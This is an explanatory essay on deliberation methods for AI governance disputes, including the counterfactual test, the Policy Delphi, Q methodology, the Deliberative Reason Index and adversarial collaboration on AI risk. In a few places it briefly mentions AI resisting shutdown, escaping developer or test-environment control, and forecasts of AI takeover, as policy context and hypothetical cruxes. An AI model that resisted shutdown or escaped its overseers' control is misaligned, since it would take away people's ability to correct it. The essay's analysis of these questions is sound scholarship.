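# How to deliberate about AI when the parties disagree about its purpose

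## What it means to disagree about what AI is for

Deliberation is discussion in which people who have to make a decision together try to reach it by giving each other reasons. Most formal procedures for deliberation assume that the participants want the same outcome and disagree about how to achieve it. For instance, a hospital board comparing two treatments can usually assume that all its members want the patients to recover.

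AI governance (the laws, company policies and international arrangements that steer AI development) often lacks that common starting point. People disagree about what AI systems should pursue, how fast companies should build them and who has the right to decide. Some of these disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts and forecasts. Those are disputes over ends, and they need to be handled differently from disputes over facts or means.

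### Facts, means and ends

A factual dispute is about what is true or what will happen. The most consequential one in AI is about how likely catastrophe is. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, predicted that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months. Many people doubt such forecasts. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes a community of researchers, mostly concerned with bias and inequality, who considered uncontrollable AI a negligible possibility for the foreseeable future. Events will eventually show who was right, but perhaps too late to inform any decisions.

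In a dispute over means, the parties accept the same goal and disagree about how to achieve it. For example, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) in their own AI research. The wait is meant to keep AI from speeding up its own development beyond control. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by about four months, and the 14-day version Anthropic has adopted by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. This disagreement is about how well the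 proposal would work, and it doesn't depend on what AI is for.

One dispute over ends is whether an AI model should put human control above doing good. In the constitution for its model Claude, Anthropic explicitly ranks not undermining human oversight above acting ethically. The company's stated reason is that current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, writes in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that benefiting humanity is its own goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Its reason is respect for human autonomy. If OpenAI trained a model to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be judging morality for everyone.

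If researchers could prove that a model's values were excellent, Anthropic's stated reason for its ranking would no longer apply, but OpenAI's still would. Although the two companies want similar behaviour from today's models, no amount of evidence would resolve part of their disagreement.

Real disputes usually mix disagreements about ends, facts and means. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, quotes Amodei's view that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and answers that the United States should pause its AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Most of Lifland's argument is about facts and means, not about whether a country's lead matters more than shared safety. Lifland argues that reaching very low risk would take many years of slowdown, and that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough because the American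 lead is much shorter than that. If the talks failed, Lifland too would resume development rather than lose to China, so the two may differ less about ends than their policies suggest.

People can also mistake a disagreement about values for a purely factual one. Bristow and colleagues found that researchers worried about bias and those worried about extinction differed in their values "independently of the probability they assign to catastrophic outcomes". The extinction group mainly wanted to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while its critics gave priority to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. A perfect forecast of the extinction risk would have settled their disagreement about probability, but not about whose interests to put first.

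### Why the usual methods stall

Cost-benefit analysis adds up the gains and losses of each option in a common unit. Somebody first has to choose the unit and how to convert each gain and loss into it, and in a dispute over purpose, the parties are fighting about that choice.

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) shows that two planners with the same forecasts can make very different decisions about AI if they value extra consumption differently. In its simple economic model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and carries a 1 percent yearly risk of human extinction. A planner who wants to maximise expected welfare should keep using AI until a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the risk. Jones puts that value at about 6 in the United States today. How long it takes to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its worth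 as people get richer. If it loses worth slowly (economists call this case logarithmic utility), consumption has to grow 55-fold, so the planner runs AI for 40 years and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses worth somewhat faster, a 57 percent rise is enough, and the planner stops after 4.5 years with a total risk of 4 percent.

The worth of extra consumption is partly a fact that surveys and market behaviour can reveal. But Jones notes that people with different incomes and attitudes to risk will feel very differently about using AI, so choosing a single figure for everyone means deciding whose attitudes count. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a later study of the same trade-off, also reaches a conclusion that depends on an assumption about welfare. It favours caution, with far more spending on safety, unless welfare is assumed to be able to grow without limit.

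Jones found one exception to the second planner's caution: AI that makes people live much longer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom analyzes this possibility in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average and that medicine designed by a superintelligence would raise this to 1,400. If x is the risk that launching the superintelligence kills everyone, a launch lengthens the average remaining life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. This result counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom sets aside the impersonal standard, which also counts possible future generations, and notes that under it even very long delays can be best if they lower the risk of extinction.

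An example shows how the two standards compare. It uses Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years, and the other figures are made up. Suppose two parties agree that launching superintelligence today carries a 20 percent risk of killing everyone, that 60 years of safety research would cut the risk to 5 percent, and that nothing else threatens human survival in the meantime. They also agree that people now alive would live another 30 years on average during the wait, and that one in five would still be alive when it ended.

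| | Launch now | Wait 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 95% |
| Further years a person now alive can expect | 1,120 | about 300 |

A party that cares most about people now alive will want to launch, while one that cares most about humanity having a future will want to wait. Neither has made an error. With the other forecasts fixed, they rank the two policies in opposite order at every agreed launch risk between 5 and about 79 percent, not just at 20 percent. They could give each standard a weight and add them up, but then they would have to agree on the weights, which is the original dispute again.

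Expert consensus does not resolve this disagreement either. A panel of forecasters can replace a wide range of risk estimates with a single number, but in the example both parties already accept the number. If the experts then vote on which row of the table matters more, their knowledge of AI gives that vote no special weight. OpenAI similarly says that a more intelligent model still cannot work out from its intelligence alone which trade-offs to make between values.

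Ordinary risk assessment multiplies the likelihood of each harm by its severity and compares the result with a level of risk that somebody has declared tolerable. In the example, the parties disagree about severity. One believes a 60-year delay means the death of most people now alive and puts this at the top of the list of harms, while the other considers those deaths ordinary mortality and would not list them at all. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) argue that facts cannot resolve value conflicts like this one because the parties partly disagree about which facts matter.

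Evidence can resolve a disagreement about policy even when the parties still disagree about ends. When Jones doubles the yearly extinction risk from 1 to 2 percent, both planners shut AI down at once, despite their different values. It therefore helps to find out early how much of a dispute is factual, which requires separate tests.

### The parties

The companies that train frontier models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, hold most of the immediate power over what AI systems do. They compete with one another and do not always speak for their employees. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of such companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argued that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

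Governments settle some of these disputes and are parties to others. According to Fortune (2026), by late July 2026 the Trump administration had spent two months restricting frontier models and releasing them selectively, with few published rules. Export controls took two Anthropic models out of use for several weeks. These disputes also take place at lower levels of government. A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) calls on all frontier labs to negotiate a common pacing framework that outsiders can verify.

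The public is the largest party and the least organised. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains why its absence from deliberation matters even when the technology works. An AI system can perform almost perfectly and transparently while serving one group's goals at another's expense. Asking whether the system acts on "human values" obscures whose values those are.

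These parties are in several disputes in 2026. One is over the pace of development and who should control it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and observes that the man proposing the rules runs the company that is winning the race. Another is over military use. The US Department of Defense demanded to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A third is over whether AI systems could have interests that deserve weight, and two labs have taken different positions in writing.

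### Behaviour documents

Those positions appear in behaviour documents, which are labs' published statements of how their models should act, such as constitutions, model specifications and codes of conduct. *Positive Alignment* (2026) describes a shift from opaque internal policies to public texts with numbered versions. The documents have also become much longer. According to *Living constitutions* (2026), Anthropic's first constitution had fewer than 350 words, and its researchers chose the principles ad hoc for an experiment. The January 2026 version has 79 pages.

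These texts are meant to shape the models as well as describe them. Anthropic uses its constitution at several stages of training, and has Claude generate training examples from it and rank possible answers against it. The company wrote the constitution primarily for the model to learn from and included reasons for the values, while OpenAI wrote its Model Spec mainly for human readers. The Spec sets out a chain of command for cases where instructions from OpenAI, software developers and users conflict. It has a small set of hard rules that developers and users cannot override, and many defaults that they can. Both companies caution that their models do not yet fully behave as the documents describe.

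Company staff write these documents. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, anyone at the company can propose changes, and the company collects public feedback. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. Microsoft consulted experts on its draft code, then opened it to six weeks of public comment. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) gives the draft's length as 37 pages. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) reports that the draft rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights, while Anthropic calls itself "deeply uncertain" about Claude's moral status.

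In every case the company makes the final decision, which the legal scholar Gilad Abiri regards as the central defect. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), Abiri credits Anthropic with unusual openness but argues that openness does not amount to authority, because publishing a text does not make its authors answerable to the people it affects. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes up Abiri's proposed remedy, a set of rules that a political community adopts and amends through public procedures.

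A behaviour document, whoever wrote it, is useful to anyone convening a deliberation because it lets the parties argue about specific sentences rather than vaguely about values. OpenAI reports that its staff could often reach real consensus once they had written down the trade-offs precisely. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since people who chose to work at the same company probably share more goals than the parties to most AI disputes.

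### Results short of agreement

LaCroix argues that no technical design can make AI fit the values of people who disagree with one another. Institutions have to manage the conflict over time, and they can sensibly ask whether a system is "aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost". Deliberation about AI's purpose deserves a similarly modest standard. It can fail to produce agreement and still produce one of the following.

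- A clearer disagreement. The parties still want different things, but they agree on which values, beliefs and options are legitimate parts of the dispute. Political theorists call this meta-consensus. In the example of the two launch policies, it would mean that both parties sign the same table and accept that each row is a reasonable thing to care about.
- Terms accepted for different reasons. Microsoft's draft forbids its models to resist shutdown, and Microsoft declares that people matter more than AI. Anthropic wants Claude to accept human correction because nobody can yet be sure of a model's values. Each could sign the other's rule without signing the other's reasons.
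- A decision with recorded dissent. Somebody with the authority to decide does so, and the losing side puts its objections on record, where a later review can find them. This suits choices with a deadline, such as whether to release a model.
- Separate rules for separate groups. OpenAI already lets adult users change many defaults and adds safeguards for those under 18. The approach works only where one group's choice leaves the others alone. It offers nothing on whether to launch superintelligence, because nobody can launch it just for the people who are willing to take the risk.
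- Continued contest under accepted rules. The parties go on fighting over the end itself, through elections, courts or successive versions of a document, and each accepts a defeat because it can try again. That bargain depends on there being a next round, so it is weakest for decisions that nobody could reverse.

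## Finding out whether a dispute is about facts or ends

Before choosing a method for handling a dispute, a convener can find out what kind of dispute it is in four steps.

1. Ask each party to suppose that the other's forecasts are right, and see whether its position changes.
2. Collect cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change a party's position.
3. Have each party restate the other's view until the other accepts the wording.
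4. Map the positions that remain.

Parties need to know what kind of disagreement they have because different kinds need different remedies. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, suggest research for disagreements about facts and causes, negotiation for disagreements about values, and translation when people use the same word to mean different things. They cite earlier experiments in which people who read short descriptions of conflicts could tell causal disagreements from moral ones. Telling them apart in one's own dispute is probably harder.

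### The counterfactual test

Suppose a lab wants to release a model and a critic wants to stop the release. The lab thinks the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a serious cyberattack, and the critic thinks the chance is 1 in 10. The convener asks each side what it would do if the other's figure were right.

If both the lab and the critic would switch sides given a different forecast of the risk, the dispute is factual and they should look for a better estimate. If neither would switch, they disagree about something other than the forecast, such as who may decide. The critic might say, for example, that no company should make this decision alone, however low the risk. If only the lab would switch, evidence of danger could end the dispute, but evidence of safety could not.

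Testing the parties on a single pair of numbers can hide a difference in their ends. Jones's two planners disagree about running AI at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent but agree to stop at 2 percent, so a test at 2 percent would miss the difference in their values. It is better to ask each party at what point its position would change. In the earlier example of the two launch policies, the party that puts people now alive first would launch at any risk up to about 79 percent, while the party that puts humanity's survival first would launch only below 5 percent. They share every other forecast, so the gap between these thresholds comes entirely from their ends.

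The convener should also ask each party to assume all of the other's forecasts, because a party may be relying on a prediction that nobody has mentioned. For example, a lab that assumes a high risk of cyberattack might still release its model because it expects a rival to release something worse next month. If nobody asks about the rival, the lab will seem to disagree about ends.

The parties may also answer strategically. A company that says it would stop at a 10 percent risk gives its critics a commitment to quote, and a campaign group that admits it would accept a release at 1 in 1,000 may lose supporters. Private or anonymous answers reduce this problem.

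### Cruxes and restatements

A crux has to be specific enough that the parties can later tell whether somebody has answered it. For example, they could ask whether outside testers can get a particular model to break out of its test environment within a month, rather than whether AI is dangerous. Each party writes down its cruxes and, for each one, the answer that would change its mind and the policy it would then support. The questions on both lists are the most useful to research. The next section describes a forecasting project on AI risk that searched for such questions systematically.

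The wording of the convener's questions affects the answers. Truong and colleagues quote advice from Cronin and Weingart, who study conflict in teams. When asked what they are trying to do, people usually answer with a conclusion. They are more likely to reveal their assumptions when asked how they classify the situation, what they intend to change and how that change would achieve their objectives.

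Restating the other side's view brings out its unstated premises. Truong and colleagues analyzed arguments about AI from a podcast and found that about 96 percent relied on at least one unstated premise. Speakers left more than 90 percent of their moral premises unstated. A party restating its opponent's argument must guess at these premises, and the opponent can then correct the guess. The exercise also exposes disputes about words. For example, two people can argue about whether a model is "under control" when one means that it follows instructions and the other means that its developers could shut it down.

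This step carries some risk. Truong and colleagues mention an experiment in which people became less open to opposing arguments once they learned that the other person thought differently from them, and suspect that this set off a reaction based on group identity. It may therefore be safer to discuss differences over particular sentences than to tell the parties they have different worldviews.

### The Policy Delphi

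The Delphi method collects opinions from a group without a meeting. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes its usual form, in which a small team sends out a questionnaire, summarises the answers and writes a new questionnaire based on them. Respondents see how the group answered and can revise their own views. They don't learn who gave which answer, so nobody can win through rank and nobody has to defend an opinion to save face.

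Researchers developed the Delphi method to get a reliable consensus from experts. In 1970 Murray Turoff adapted it for policy questions on which the experts were unlikely to agree. His version, the Policy Delphi, is meant to bring out the strongest opposing positions and the reasons behind them.

1. The team states the issue and lists some options, and respondents add any that are missing.
2. Respondents rate each option for desirability and feasibility. They also rate the supporting claims for importance and for how confident they are that the claims are true.
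3. The team finds the items on which the ratings split and asks people at both ends for their reasons.
4. Everybody reads the reasons, rates those too and can revise earlier answers.
5. The team reports the best case for and against each option, along with the splits that remain.

The method is useful for diagnosis because it rates desirability and feasibility on separate scales. Suppose the option is a 60-day wait before a lab uses a new model in its own research. If respondents all find the wait desirable but split over whether it is feasible, they disagree about means. If they agree on its feasibility and likely effects but split over its desirability, they probably disagree about ends. But a desirability rating can depend on an unstated forecast, so the team should put the counterfactual question to the people who gave the highest and lowest ratings.

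Averages would hide all of this, because on a four-point scale a group split evenly between 1 and 4 has the same average as a group split evenly between 2 and 3. Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, object to averaging and majority voting in AI development for a similar reason. When people label training examples and the majority label wins, the minority's judgment can be lost. Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend that participants share their justifications as well as their verdicts.

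The main weakness of a Policy Delphi is the power of the team that runs it. The team words the items and decides which reasons to pass on, and respondents who never meet have little chance to notice a slanted summary. If one party to the dispute is paying for the exercise, representatives of both sides should check each summary before it goes out.

### Q methodology

Q methodology, devised by the psychologist William Stephenson, identifies which opinions tend to go together in the same people. If an ordinary survey showed that 60 percent of respondents want slower AI development, a Q study could show that some of them are worried about extinction and others about jobs, and that the two groups agree on little else.

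The researcher collects statements about the issue from articles, speeches and interviews, and picks a few dozen that cover the range of opinion. Each participant then sorts them on a grid from "most agree" to "most disagree". The grid has only a few places at each end, so participants have to decide what matters most to them.

Next, the researcher calculates the correlation between each pair of participants' sorts. Identical sorts have a correlation of 1, exact opposites have −1, and unrelated sorts have about 0. The researcher then uses factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding clusters in correlations, to identify groups of people who sorted the statements similarly. For each group, the researcher works out a typical sort and interprets it as a viewpoint, often with the help of interviews. The results show which statements divide the viewpoints and which ones they share.

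Forced sorting suits disputes over ends. Nearly everyone would agree both that AI should cure diseases and that it should stay under human control, but when they place these statements on the grid, they have to show which they care about more.

Participants are usually few and hand-picked, so a Q study cannot show how common each viewpoint is in the population. It can also miss a viewpoint if none of the statements express it. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI's harms to marginalised communities, holds that people should refuse harmful systems even when they are technically feasible. If every statement were about how fast to build AI, DAIR's staff could not express that view by sorting them.

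### Three forms of meta-consensus

Once the positions are mapped, the parties can ask whether they agree on what they disagree about, which is called meta-consensus. Dryzek and Niemeyer distinguish three forms of it in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006).

- **Normative meta-consensus** is agreement that the disputed values are legitimate. In Northern Ireland, for example, each side can accept that the other's British or Irish identity is a valid concern without sharing it.
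- **Epistemic meta-consensus** is agreement that the disputed beliefs are credible. Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent might accept that a reasonable person could put it at 20 percent.
- **Preference meta-consensus** is agreement on which options are open and how they relate to one another, for instance that they run from faster to slower development. This can also make a later vote less arbitrary.

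A convener can check for each form separately. Two parties may respect each other's values but regard each other's forecasts as propaganda. They then need a source of evidence that both trust.

Meta-consensus is not always a good sign. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that its content and how people reached it need scrutiny. A lab that draws up the list of options might get everyone to accept a list that omits the option of not building the system.

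### The Deliberative Reason Index

In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) paired meta-consensus with a second goal, which they called inter-subjective rationality. Roughly, it means that people should agree about policies to the same degree that they share reasons. The Deliberative Reason Index measures this consistency.

*How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) explains how to calculate the index. Before and after deliberating, participants privately rate 20 to 40 statements about the issue, called considerations, and rank a handful of policies. For every pair of participants, the researcher calculates one correlation between their ratings of the considerations (r) and another between their rankings of the policies (q). With the usual scaling, the index is 1 minus twice the average gap between r and q. A score of 1 means perfect consistency, and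 a score of 0 means the average gap is one half.

In this small, made-up example, Ana and Ben are discussing a powerful new model. Each ranks five considerations and four policies. A rank of 1 means "agree most" for considerations and "prefer most" for policies.

| | Ana before | Ben before | Ana after | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Considerations* | | | | |
| AI could cure people who are ill now | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
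| Future generations count as much as we do | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| A rival country would overtake us | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Companies can't be trusted to test their own models | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Nobody can verify what this model will do | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| *Policies* | | | | |
| Release it now | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Release it after outside tests | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Keep it for internal use | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
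| Stop training such models | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The rank correlation is calculated by squaring the difference between the two people's ranks on each item, adding up the squares, dividing the total by 20 for five items or by 10 for four, and subtracting the result from 1. Before the discussion, the squares for the five considerations add up to 14, so r is 1 − 14/20, or 0.3. The squares for the four policies also add up to 14, so q is 1 − 14/10, or −0.4. The gap between r and q is 0.7, and the index is 1 − 1.4, or −0.4.

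After the discussion, the squares for the considerations add up to 30, so r is −0.5. The policy rankings haven't changed, so the gap shrinks to 0.1 and the index rises to 0.8. Ana and Ben still want different policies, and they now agree less about the considerations too. But Ben has worked out that he wanted tests all along because nobody can verify what the model will do, not because of the rival country, which both had ranked first. Ana now knows that this is the concern she would have to answer.

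Deliberation in real forums also sometimes brings people closer together. Niemeyer and colleagues describe a citizens' jury of 12 people in Queensland, Australia, on the future of a road through a protected rainforest. The jurors already agreed on many considerations, but misleading claims by both environmental and development interests had polarised them over what to do. The jury's score on the researchers' index rose from −0.07 to 0.49 as the jurors' agreement on policy caught up with their agreement on the considerations.

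The index rose in 16 of 19 forums, and taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average. It rose most where organisers first helped the group build trust and had participants write their own rules for the discussion. Longer forums did no better than short ones. When the issue was very complex, forums with more direct influence on policy tended to score lower, perhaps because participants began to act strategically. Many AI governance issues are this complex, so it makes sense to finish working out whether a dispute is about facts or ends before negotiations start.

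The index doesn't measure whether the considerations are true, so a group with consistent but false beliefs can get a perfect score. It also gives the same score to clarified disagreement and to conformity. If Ben had copied all of Ana's answers, their index would have been 1. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that participants answer in private, and that their plots show many pairs becoming more consistent while still disagreeing. Scores can also improve because people leave. In one forum, committed climate sceptics walked out when they realised they would not prevail, and the remaining group's index went up. All 19 forums were in Western countries, and the analysis covers only 387 of their 722 participants.

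Another problem is that the index can give high scores to groups that answer completely at random. In *Correcting Low-Signal Sensitivity in the Deliberative Reason Index*, Veri (2026), one of the index's creators, simulated such groups. They scored about 0.39 with 30 members and 0.68 with 100, which a reader could easily mistake for good reasoning. This happens because two correlations close to zero are also close to each other, and the formula counts that closeness as consistency. The simulations used a version of the index that compares two halves of a group rather than pairs of people, so the figures may not carry over to every study. Veri proposes giving less credit to weak correlations, which brings the random scores close to zero. In five real Swiss cases, the correction hardly changed the results.

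### What podcast guests disagree about

Truong and colleagues tried to find the source of the dispute about AI risk from public statements. They analyzed 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, whose long interviews often feature AI researchers and technology executives. Two language models independently broke each argument into premises, including unstated ones, and a third model reconciled their answers. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and moral judgments.

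The researchers paired each of the 26 optimistic arguments about extinction risk with each of the 43 pessimistic ones, and found a real disagreement in 1,072 of the 1,118 pairs. They used the models to look for the root of each disagreement, meaning the earliest conflict that did not depend on another one. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun held that people can control AI's behaviour through design, while the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy held that controlling superintelligence is impossible. The models classed that root as factual.

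| Type of premise | Share of roots | Expected share if roots followed how common each type was |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 37% | 28% |
| Forecast | 27% | 15% |
| Current fact | 19% | 38% |
| Definition | 17% | 4% |
| Moral | 1% | 15% |

The pattern was similar for the 39 disagreements about AI and employment. Fifty-nine percent stemmed from different views about cause and effect, usually about whether earlier waves of technology are a good guide to AI's effects, and none stemmed from moral differences.

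If this holds generally, many quarrels about AI are disputes over facts and could in principle end. However, Truong and colleagues trace many of the causal disagreements to whether people see AI as something they design or as something that emerges unpredictably from training, and they think evidence can do little to settle the deepest of these questions. The counterfactual test is still useful in such cases, because a pessimist who would support building superintelligence if people could control it by design shares the optimists' ends.

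Values may well matter more than the table suggests. Academics and technology executives made up more than 60 percent of the speakers on AI risk, and about 88 percent of the speakers were men. People who are harmed by AI but don't build or study it had little part in these conversations. The 1,072 disagreements also come from only 69 arguments, which the researchers reused in different pairs.

The method may also undercount moral disagreement. Speakers rarely stated their values, so the language models had to fill them in, and for Yampolskiy they supplied premises such as "Humanity being destroyed is bad". People disagree about how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and a premise that nobody on the podcast is likely to dispute doesn't capture that disagreement. In an earlier study that Truong and colleagues cite, language models attributed conflicts to causal beliefs too often. The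 method also allowed only one root per pair, even when the pair disagreed about both causes and values.

The choice of topic matters even more. Most of these arguments were about how large a danger is. The two parties in the launch example agree completely on that and disagree only about what to do, so a search for optimists and pessimists about extinction would miss their disagreement.

Other writing about AI shows more conflict over ends. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared a problem statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, DAIR's research philosophy, and a manifesto by the technology investor Marc Andreessen. The institute warns of extinction and puts human survival first, DAIR wants justice for marginalised communities and a redistribution of power, and Andreessen wants growth and abundance. The comparison probably overstates the conflict, because it uses only one text per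 camp and people write manifestos to proclaim values. But Bristow and colleagues also found that researchers' values differed whatever probability they gave to catastrophe. Together, these findings are enough reason to test for a dispute over ends even when both sides talk only about facts.

### Signs of a wrong diagnosis

The clearest sign that a supposedly factual dispute is about something else is that the parties keep their positions even after new evidence resolves a crux they had agreed on. The convener should then ask each party what else it would need to see to change its position. A party that names a new crux each time the last one is settled is probably defending an end.

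Stubbornness alone does not prove that a dispute is about ends. Cronin and Weingart argue that people who frame a problem differently also interpret new information differently, so each side may think the same result confirms its view. The parties may also distrust whoever produced the result. These explanations are easier to tell apart if the parties write down beforehand which result would count for which side.

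Another sign is a long argument over a number that wouldn't change what either side does. If two parties are arguing about whether a risk is 5 or 10 percent, and neither would change its policy anywhere between 1 and 50 percent, the forecast is a distraction from their actual disagreement.

People also make the opposite mistake and treat a factual dispute as a clash of values. The Queensland jurors might have looked like environmentalists facing developers, but the two sides shared many concerns. One sign of this mistake is that the parties describe each other's goals in the same words they use for their own. Another is a compromise that makes no sense to either side. For example, one party may think a model is harmless while the other thinks it could escape its developers' control. Halving the testing period just averages two forecasts, at least one of which is wrong, while a better test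 might satisfy both parties.

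## Adversarial collaboration

Opponents who have found a crux can try to resolve it through an adversarial collaboration. They agree in advance on a test or question that bears on their dispute, work on it jointly and publish the result under all their names. Scientists developed the method because the usual exchange of critical articles lets each side pick its own test and dismiss the other's.

### Origins and procedure

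The psychologists Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke published an early adversarial collaboration in 1988. Latham and Erez had obtained conflicting results on whether people perform better when they help set their goals than when someone else assigns them. With Locke as the third party, they compared their procedures and designed new experiments together. Much of the conflict arose because Latham's experimenters had given people a reason for the assigned goal, while Erez's had only told them what it was.

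In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman used the method to study a well-known error of judgement. Many people who read a description of a politically active woman think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig held that the error would disappear if researchers asked how many women out of a group fit each category, and worded the question clearly. He proposed two wordings, and Kahneman expected only one of them to work. They ran the experiments with Mellers as arbiter. With both wordings, the error persisted when the list of categories included unrelated fillers and disappeared without them. Neither side's predictions fully held, and Hertwig and Kahneman published different interpretations of the result.

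A typical collaboration has five steps.

1. The convener recruits opponents who are willing to learn from each other, and an arbiter whom both sides trust.
2. The parties agree on definitions. Some disputes turn out to be about words and end here.
3. Each party writes down what it predicts and which results would change its view. Together they fix the test and the analysis, and promise to publish whatever they find.
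4. Somebody with little stake in the outcome, often the arbiter or a junior researcher, analyses the data.
5. The parties write up the results together and state what they still disagree about.

Many teams now register their plans publicly before they collect data. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, rigidity-of-extremes, or symmetry* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies registered this way, with 6,181 participants in total. The studies tested three rival hypotheses about how political ideology relates to people's readiness to change their beliefs in response to evidence.

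The third step can go wrong because every side has to make a prediction. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from a collaboration between proponents of rival theories of consciousness, notes that this requirement can lead the sides to compromise on tests of peripheral claims. An AI lab and its critics might similarly settle on a benchmark score that is easy to measure but has no effect on what either side wants to do.

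### The Forecasting Research Institute project

The most detailed use of the method on AI took place in April and May 2023, when Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined such a catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the study, and the journal *Risk Analysis* published a version of it, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in December 2025.

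The project followed a forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record of predicting events, mostly geopolitical ones a year or two ahead. Neither group persuaded the other. Some readers suspected that the groups had spent too little time on each other's arguments.

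The new project therefore gave them more time and help. Eleven participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with somebody from the other group. On these calls they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes that would resolve by 2030.

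| Median forecast of existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the collaboration. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. In a survey at the end, each group listed the other side's best arguments much as that side did itself, so misunderstanding does not explain the result either.

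The groups agreed on more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the concerned group a 40 percent chance, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life much worse within the next thousand years. They differed mainly on timing. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

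Rosenberg and colleagues trace part of the remaining disagreement to general views about evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. No experiment on an AI model could easily settle which starting point is better, even though the question is about what will happen rather than what anyone wants.

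The gap in forecasts also mattered less for policy than its size implies. One sceptic wrote that a 1 percent chance of 60 percent of humanity dying should get the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, because both are far too high. If the other sceptics agreed, the two groups could have supported the same precautions without closing the gap.

### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. To rank the 33 most promising, the organisers needed to measure how much each answer would change people's minds.

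One example in the report has a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25 percent. The participant thinks a certain event has a 20 percent chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the participant's risk estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent. The average of the two estimates, weighted by their chances, is

0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25.

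The forecast the participant expects to hold, on average, after learning the answer has to equal the current forecast. If the participant expected the answer to lower the estimate on average, the estimate should already be lower. The expected change is therefore zero. But the estimate has a 20 percent chance of falling by 18.8 points and an 80 percent chance of rising by 4.7 points, so the average size of the shift is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 points.

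Rosenberg and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead of points, because they consider a change from 0.1 to 0.2 percent more significant than one from 15 to 18. They first define the distance from an old estimate q to a new estimate p:

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

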